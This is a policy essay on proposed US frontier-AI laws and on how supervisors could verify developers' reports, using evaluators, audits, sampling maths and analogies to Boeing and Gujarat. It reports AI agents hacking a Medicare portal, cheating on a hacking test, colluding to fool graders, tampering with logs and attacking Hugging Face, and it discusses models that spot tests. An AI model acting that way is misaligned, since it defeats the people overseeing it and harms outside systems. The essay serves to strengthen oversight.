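In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the developers, and would have to notify the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours.

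The government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect the developer from arbitrary or politically motivated orders. But as Baker Botts notes, none of the incidents that developers have disclosed caused harm on that scale. The department would therefore have to persuade the judge with forecasts about a technology that experts disagree on, while the developer's specialists argued the other side.

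In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went much further than the October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants developers to assess risks before they train or internally deploy an advanced model, and wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent tests. Non-government specialists, called embedded evaluators, would have standing, "employee-like access" inside developers. Developers might also have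 to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Some safety experts said that even this would not stop the most dangerous advances. Still, the change between October and November suggests that public criticism can shift a developer's position within weeks, and that legislators should not treat a developer's first offer as the most it would accept.

Developers have useful knowledge about what oversight is workable and may sincerely want it, but they also have commercial interests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many of their safety concerns are genuine, but points out that cheaper competitors threaten their business. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that models with published weights trail the leading closed American ones by just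 over four months. A law that applied only to the largest developers would mostly burden the companies proposing it. The risk that a law protects them from rivals grows if it makes every new competitor pay for the same audits, or restricts the publication of weights without good safety reasons.

### The main designs compared

| Proposal | Companies covered | Who inspects or tests | What can stop a model | Who is in charge |
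|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | Those above fixed computation and spending thresholds | Resident examiners; a separate federal team before internal use and release | The developer's approved framework; emergency orders | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal use and release | The commerce secretary | Commerce Department |
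| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones | Independent verification organisations | A government order | Commerce Department |
| FINRA-style body | Frontier developers, at first voluntarily | The body itself, up to 30 days before release | Taking part would become a condition of US deployment | An industry-funded body under a public agency |
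| Ball's private governance | Developers that opt in | Private bodies | No direct power; a developer can lose its certificate | Private bodies that the government authorises |
| OpenAI framework | Frontier developers | The government's testing centre, before release; private assessors | The testing centre has no power to block | Federal government |
| Anthropic's October draft | Very large models, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research a year | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Commerce Department |

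The designs with the most depth put the government in charge of both access and testing, but they give the regulator little independence from politicians. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, and the testing centre's staff already report informally to the White House. A secretary who wanted to please the industry could leave the SAFE AI Act's blocking power unused, and outsiders might never learn that evaluators had recommended using it. A licensing law would at least require a decision on each model, so there would be an official to hold responsible. Making the regulator an independent commission would help less than it once would have, because the Supreme Court's June ruling lets the president dismiss the heads of at least some such bodies.

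An agency inside a department also normally needs Congress to renew its budget every year, and the testing centre's budget stayed at $10 million for three years while the models improved enormously. An industry-funded body has steadier money and more distance from the White House, but less distance from the developers. Jayapal's charter authority would be a public body that charges compulsory fees, and a legislature could add such fees to any of the three bills. A developer has much less influence when it pays a fixed fee that it cannot withhold or take elsewhere than when it pays a verifier it has chosen.

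The start date may matter as much as any of this. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, evaluators might not have to be in place until December 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. An agency needs time to recruit people and write standards, but it could place small teams at the leading developers in the meantime.

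Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so if every member voted, supporters would need votes from about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills is on the SAFE AI Act.

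## Checking what developers report about their own models

A developer can mislead a supervisor even if everything it reports is true. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a new model from its system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), system cards can give very little detail about how the developer reached its results.

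### How a true report can mislead

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stricter safeguards once a model can solve 20 out of 100 hacking tasks. The company tests its new model, finds that it solves 5, and writes in the system card that the model is well below the threshold. That conclusion may be wrong even though the count is accurate.

One possible problem is the design of the test. If the tasks need a tool that the testers did not provide, the model's low score may reflect only the missing tool. Another is how hard the testers tried to draw out what the model can do. For example, they may have allowed only one attempt per task, while a real attacker could make several. If the model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any one attempt, it will solve about 5 with one attempt per task. With ten attempts, its chance of solving a given task is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%,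 so it will solve about 40, twice the threshold.

The raw logs, which record what the model did at each step, might also reveal successes that the score missed. Perhaps the model broke into eight more targets but gave its answers in the wrong format, so the grading software marked them as failures. Nobody would notice without reading the logs. Someone also has to interpret the score, because "well below the threshold" is less reassuring if the previous model solved none of the tasks.

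The company can also leave results out of the system card. It may have tried other tasks on which the model did much better, then dropped them because the team considered them unrealistic. That judgement may be honest, but a team that wants to launch on time has more reason to question a result that could delay the launch than a reassuring one.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The company decided not to disclose the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. But a supervisor would want to know how often similar incidents happen, and can't find out if the company reports only one of each type.

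### Reading the company's records

The easiest check is to compare a developer's report with its earlier ones, which requires no special access. If the tests in the last system card allowed the model ten attempts per task and those in the new one allow one, an examiner should ask why. This check misses anything the developer has always misreported in the same way. Developers also have good reasons to change their tests as models improve, so many differences will be innocent.

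An examiner can learn much more from raw logs and transcripts, though not about dangers that nobody tested for. The examiner needs access to the company's own systems, including the records of failed and abandoned runs. In the hacking example, the examiner would find the eight misgraded tasks in the logs, and probably the results the company left out.

A supervisor may also have far too much to read. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for past misbehaviour by its agents. The search used around 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. CAISSI's annual budget would pay for less than three weeks of this search. A supervisor would have to search the logs with AI tools, and its staff could read only a small part themselves. If the best tool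 is the developer's own model, the supervisor would again depend on the developer.

Interviews can fill some gaps in the logs if examiners are allowed to question staff at any level, preferably without a manager present. An engineer might explain why the team dropped the embarrassing tasks, even if nobody wrote the reason down. However, staff can only report what they understand. The OpenAI engineers who noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026 did not grasp its significance until July, so their answers to an examiner in May could have been honest but badly incomplete.

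### Repeating tests and running new ones

To rerun a company's test, an examiner needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and tools, the grading software and enough computing power. Rerunning the test would reveal an invented or miscopied score, but not the most serious problem in the example, because an examiner who repeated the test faithfully would also allow one attempt per task and find that the model solved about 5.

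Chance also makes the results harder to compare. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the scores from two runs will differ by seven points or more about a third of the time, even when both are reported honestly. A modest gap between the company's score and the examiner's is therefore weak evidence of misreporting, unless the examiner repeats the test many times.

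An independent test is a more thorough check, because the examiner chooses the tasks and the number of attempts. It should use a version of the model without safeguards, as the federal testers do in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Those testers also bring their own tools to an isolated environment that the government controls, and they run tests the company has never seen, so it can't prepare the model for them.

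Developers should not find it hard to supply such a version. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. The examiner still has to confirm that the company has handed over the right model, because a company can adapt one model into several variants and keep changing each one.

Independent testing also takes time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but gave it four, NPR reports. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Testers who find no danger in four days may have run out of time, though any danger they do find is probably real.

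Supervisors with access to several developers can give all their models the same test. If five similar models solve about 40 hacking tasks and the sixth solves 5, either the sixth is unusually weak or someone has tested it badly. The comparison can't detect mistakes that every company makes. It also works less well when one model is far ahead of the others, which is when a supervisor would most want a reliable answer.

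### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators told NPR they are concerned that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that people are "losing the ability to evaluate them" when the models believe nobody is watching.

A government test may repeat the developer's mistake. If a model behaves well in both tests, the second result seems to confirm the first, even though both may show only how the model behaves when it expects a test. Logs of ordinary work avoid some of this problem, but they cannot show what a model would do in a rare situation that has not yet come up.

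Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. If he is right, a model that games a safety test is probably doing so only to pass, which is less alarming but still makes the result unreliable.

### Computing records and a second estimate

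Computing records list which jobs ran on a developer's chips and for how long. To check them, an examiner needs access to the job-scheduling software or to an outside cloud provider's bills. The bills are better evidence because the developer cannot easily alter them, but a developer that runs its own data centres will not have any.

Records of computing use can reveal a large model that a company never mentioned, since training one uses too much computation to hide easily. They can also show that a supposedly thorough safety test ran for only a few hours. However, they do not show what a model learned, and a company could label a training run as something else.

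ARI's scenario includes another check on a company's figures. The examiners at the fictional Unicorn AI file their own estimates alongside its quarterly report on automated research, which gives the share of computation that goes to autonomous work and the share of automated output that a human reviews. If the two sets of figures differ widely, the company's report is wrong, the examiners have misunderstood something, or both.

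Comparing the examiners' estimates with Unicorn's own is clever because it tests the examiners as well as the company. A team that has grown too trusting, or never learned how the company works, may produce estimates that its head office can see are poor. But the two sets of estimates have to be independent. If the examiners take their figures from a summary that Unicorn prepared, the numbers will match even when both are wrong. The examiners would do better to work from computing records and interviews, and to file their estimates before they see Unicorn's report.

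The estimates also have to be fairly precise. If the examiners can say only that humans review between 40% and 70% of the output, Unicorn can report 65% when the true figure is 45%. The examiners and Unicorn need to agree on what counts as review, because an engineer who approves 200 changes in an hour has probably not read them.

### How many claims to check

Examiners cannot check everything, so they have to take samples. Suppose a company makes a very large number of claims about its models and 5% of them are false. An examiner picks 20 at random and checks each one perfectly. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of catching at least one false claim is:

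**1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%**

With 59 checks, the chance rises to about 95%. But real checks are imperfect. If each one exposes a false claim only half the time, 20 checks have a 40% chance of catching at least one, and the examiner needs 119 to reach 95%.

Checking a random sample of claims is a good way to find widespread carelessness, but it can easily miss a single important lie. If one claim in a report of 200 is false, a random check of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. Examiners should therefore check every claim that decides whether a safeguard applies, such as the hacking score, and randomly sample the rest.

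None of this works if the company chooses the sample. Suppose 10 of the 200 claims are false and the company knows which ones. If it hands over 20 of the 190 true claims, the examiner's chance of catching a false one drops from about 66% to zero. Asking for 100 claims would not help, because the company could fill that sample with true ones too.

A company can keep a model from being examined by leaving it off the list from which the examiner chooses. For example, it might offer a random selection of logs from every model on sale but omit an unreleased model that its own staff use. To prevent this, the examiner could require a complete list of models before choosing anything, then compare it with the computing records to check for missing models.

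### Whether misreporting pays

Even a good chance of getting caught may not deter a company if the punishment is small. Considering only the money, misreporting pays when:

**gain > chance of detection × penalty**

Suppose a false claim lets a developer with $20 billion in annual sales launch a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million. California can seek a penalty of at most $1 million for the violation, so the developer still gains $99 million if the state catches it.

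Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide sales, or $600 million for this company. At that fine, lying would be unprofitable once the chance of detection rose above one in six. If an examiner checked 20 of the 200 claims at random, the chance of finding the false one would be only 10% and the expected fine would be $60 million, so the company would still profit from lying. If the examiner checked 34, the expected fine would be $102 million and the company would lose slightly.

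These figures assume that the Commission can prove every violation it finds and always imposes the maximum. If it typically imposed a quarter of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed two in three. On the other hand, a company caught lying may also face lawsuits, lost customers and much closer supervision, and its executives might lose their jobs, although these consequences still depend on somebody discovering the lie.

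### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On June 19, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

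OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after a review that covered billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10. The break-in went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days before telling anyone in the Australian government.

The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws. As far as anyone has established, it described what the model had done fairly accurately, but it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff first saw it a day and a half later, took the portal offline on September 15, and rated the incident low impact. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until September 19.

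On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, with six examples that did not include the Medicare break-in. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", and Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives this as a likely explanation for the omission. Security is a sound reason to fix a flaw before publicising it, but it does not justify keeping the affected government uninformed.

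Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and should have given notice much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that the law let them decide whether to notify, and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In July, before OpenAI itself knew about the Medicare break-in, Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, had complained that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI", as quoted in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*.

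A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of August 12, Australia would have heard by August 15, almost four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in, and it might discourage a less careful company from searching its old logs at all. Examiners with access to OpenAI's records might have learned of the break-in in August, but they would probably not have found it before the company did.

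Services Australia's one independent check was to search its own logs to confirm that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. This was possible because the agent had broken into a computer outside OpenAI. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, there is no outside victim with records to check against the developer's account.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that his government had accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting by AI companies. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a law in 2027. It has not released the review's findings, so the public cannot judge how well government agencies responded.

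### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Relying on a regulated company can do far more harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has limited engineering staff, lets some Boeing employees approve aircraft designs on its behalf. In 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from only one of the two sensors on the outside of the plane. Faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

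The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general blamed communication gaps and guidance that did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. The audit also found that the delegation system did not ensure that the Boeing employees who approved designs were independent enough.

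*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is harsher. It accuses Boeing of trying to hide critical information from regulators, airlines and pilots in several cases, and it attributes the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". The problems the inspector general found, including poor communication, outdated guidance and overstretched engineers, could explain much of the failure without capture, though both accounts could be partly right.

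The House staff also blame faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond when the software activated by mistake. If FAA engineers had repeated Boeing's analysis with the same assumptions, they would probably have reached the same reassuring answer. A better check would have been to put ordinary pilots in a simulator, feed the software a false sensor reading and watch how they responded. For the same reason, an AI supervisor should sometimes design its own tests instead of repeating the developer's.

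Boeing had certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. The House staff think this encouraged engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition and to pay too little attention to its effects on other systems and the crew. Experts interviewed by a committee the transport secretary appointed disagreed and said a completely new certification would not have been stricter. AI supervisors will face the same question each time a developer describes a change to a model as minor.

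Boeing's penalties for earlier problems had been small. Under a settlement that took effect in 2016, it initially paid $12 million to resolve 13 FAA enforcement cases, some over known problems it had failed to fix, and risked another $24 million if it did not improve. The House staff compare this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion from 2010 to 2015. That makes the penalty look too small, because most of those profits had nothing to do with the violations. A fairer comparison is with what Boeing saved by putting off the corrections, which was presumably much less than those profits.

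Almost two years after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA still had not set up thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). An AI supervisor short of experts will be tempted to delegate to developers' employees in the same way, and it would then need enough experts of its own to check their work.

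## Outside evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

A supervisor that is short of experts can use specialists who work for neither the company nor the government, rather than delegate work to a developer's own staff as the FAA did with Boeing. The specialists would test models, read logs and interview engineers, and officials would decide what to do about the results. Scott Kupor is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force President Trump announced in October 2026. He has suggested that auditors could report to a company's board while the government keeps the power to verify compliance and enforce the law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

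Outside specialists already work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but under agreements with those companies. The United States has no supervisor to receive their findings.

### Testers, auditors, evaluators and examiners

Most outside testing so far has been brief. A developer gives a specialist group access to its new model shortly before release, and the group reports what it finds. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A tester can decline to give an opinion if that is too little time. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*.

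An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can follow up an odd result by asking for the training data or talking to the engineer who ran the test. A financial-style auditor has the narrower job of checking whether the company has kept to a stated standard. Such an auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test its safety framework promised, but has no settled standard for deciding whether those tests were good enough.

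A government examiner might do the same daily work as an embedded evaluator, but the law obliges the company to answer an examiner, and the company can't end the arrangement.

| Role | What they see | How long they stay | What they can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off tester | A model, usually just before release | Days or weeks | Report it to the developer, and publish if the contract allows |
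| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, records and staff | Months or longer | The same |
| Financial-style auditor | Evidence that the company followed a standard | A regular visit, often yearly | Give the board a critical opinion |
| Government examiner | Whatever the law lets them demand | Permanently | Demand changes or start enforcement |

### From a pledge to a deadline

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". A month later, CNBC (2026) found that it was still unsettled who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and whom they would report to.

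The White House accord followed on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and audits. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee review whether they are keeping to the accord.

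The accord had few dates until December 3, when the task force met the six signatories. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will also aim to meet by the January date. Missing these deadlines would not break any law. The companies will write the standards that the auditors are supposed to check, and may not finish them until a month after the auditors are hired.

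The deadline also doesn't specify what counts as an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its agreements with embedded evaluators support its commitments under the accord. Hiring an accounting firm to review a few documents might also meet the deadline.

Some states are writing firmer rules. In September, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets standards for the independent verification organisations that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The governor also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers should have to admit embedded evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028.

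Supporters of outside audits disagree about how much a legal duty would help. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's auditor bills, fears that companies will stage tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. He is probably right about reluctant companies, but they could do even less without a legal duty, so his point supports strict rules more than voluntary ones.

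### What the agreements allow

The first embedded evaluators at Anthropic came from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for their work directly. It justified this by the urgency of the task, but said publicly that pooled or government money would be better in the long run. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest.

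On October 15, Anthropic gave similar access to six people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The table compares four of these five arrangements, using details from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

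| Evaluator and developer | Size or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact only narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |
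| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, safety tests and approved staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not fixed publicly | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader.

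OpenAI's programme falls well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be an examiner's first concern.

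An unusual rule also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but the engineer knows that the remark may get back to the company. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

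Anthropic's terms for METR are considerably better. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, and METR may publicly say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified. No other group has these rights. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

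Anthropic likened METR's role to that of the examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The Fed's teams average about twice that size and can also draw on specialists and a head office. The METR team may still find serious problems, but if it reports none in some part of the company, that would be weak evidence that none exist there.

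### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can add within days. OpenAI admitted three people to its San Francisco offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They had two days at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

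In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had done and why. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on all of it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unauthorised message board, and hundreds eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

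OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in. The investigators' 91-page report added how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If the agents deceived the software that graded them and helped one another do it, OpenAI needs not only to close any gap in the network but also to find out whether its training rewards that behaviour.

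OpenAI's own 38-page report, published at the same time, covered the whole two months in which agents had been getting past restrictions, but in less depth. The outside investigators had to concentrate on July 7 to 13, the week OpenAI had defined as the incident. They state in their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, so the main restriction was on what they could study and for how long.

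They also had far more material than three people could read, and used AI agents to analyse most of it. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk found that the AI analysts, which used models similar to those under investigation, were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. An examiner who relied on such tools could come to accept a model's account of events even without personal contact with the developer's staff.

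According to The Decoder, METR has since said that researchers conducting a full investigation would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months. That investigation would cover only one incident, and California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit filed in November that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI.

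METR and Redwood had stricter terms for another project at OpenAI that summer, a test of the system that monitors its agents. Each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. A bank supervisor would normally test such fixes before closing a finding.

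### Four ways to lean on an evaluator

A developer can usually choose and pay its evaluator, limit or withdraw access, and review what the evaluator publishes. These powers can influence evaluators even if the developer never makes a threat. Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Refusing the developer's money removes only one of these pressures. METR does not take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of computing power encourage it to stay on good terms with them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, also point out that evaluators hired from AI companies may still own shares in them, and that others may hope to work there later. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict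 disclosures and "cool off periods", so the company at least recognises the problem.

An auditor's other business with a company can be worth more to it than the audit. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Nobody has accused Accenture of anything similar at Anthropic. But a firm that hopes to sell a developer's products to thousands of clients has an obvious reason not to announce that those products are dangerous.

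Control over publication is harder to judge because some of it is legitimate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, because waiting doesn't make that finding safer to publish.

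A second METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded programme, shows how much can be lost to redaction. From August 12 to October 29, a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

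Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His worry is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding these details. A government supervisor could have read the full version without publishing it, which is the main advantage of confidential supervision here.

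In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence that depending on Anthropic for access has not made METR unwilling to criticize the company. But outsiders have no way to find out whether METR softened or dropped other criticisms.

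### What happened when Gujarat paid the auditors

The best evidence on this question comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement.

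About half of the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements without warning, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine specks of soot and dust). Back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, so honest error is unlikely to explain them. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants audited under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst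 polluters.

The experiment is unusually convincing because plants were chosen at random for the new system. It also shows that the same kind of auditor, often from the same firms, can behave very differently when someone else pays. It can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks all began together. A government that adopted only central payment might get much less than the full effect.

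AI would also be a harder case. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with the auditor's, but two competent teams might test the same AI model and reasonably reach different results. Random assignment also needs many roughly interchangeable auditors, which Gujarat had, whereas METR and Apollo have different specialities and few rivals. The false readings in Gujarat were often close to outright fraud, but an AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to choose a mild word or skip an awkward question, and repeating the test would not expose that.

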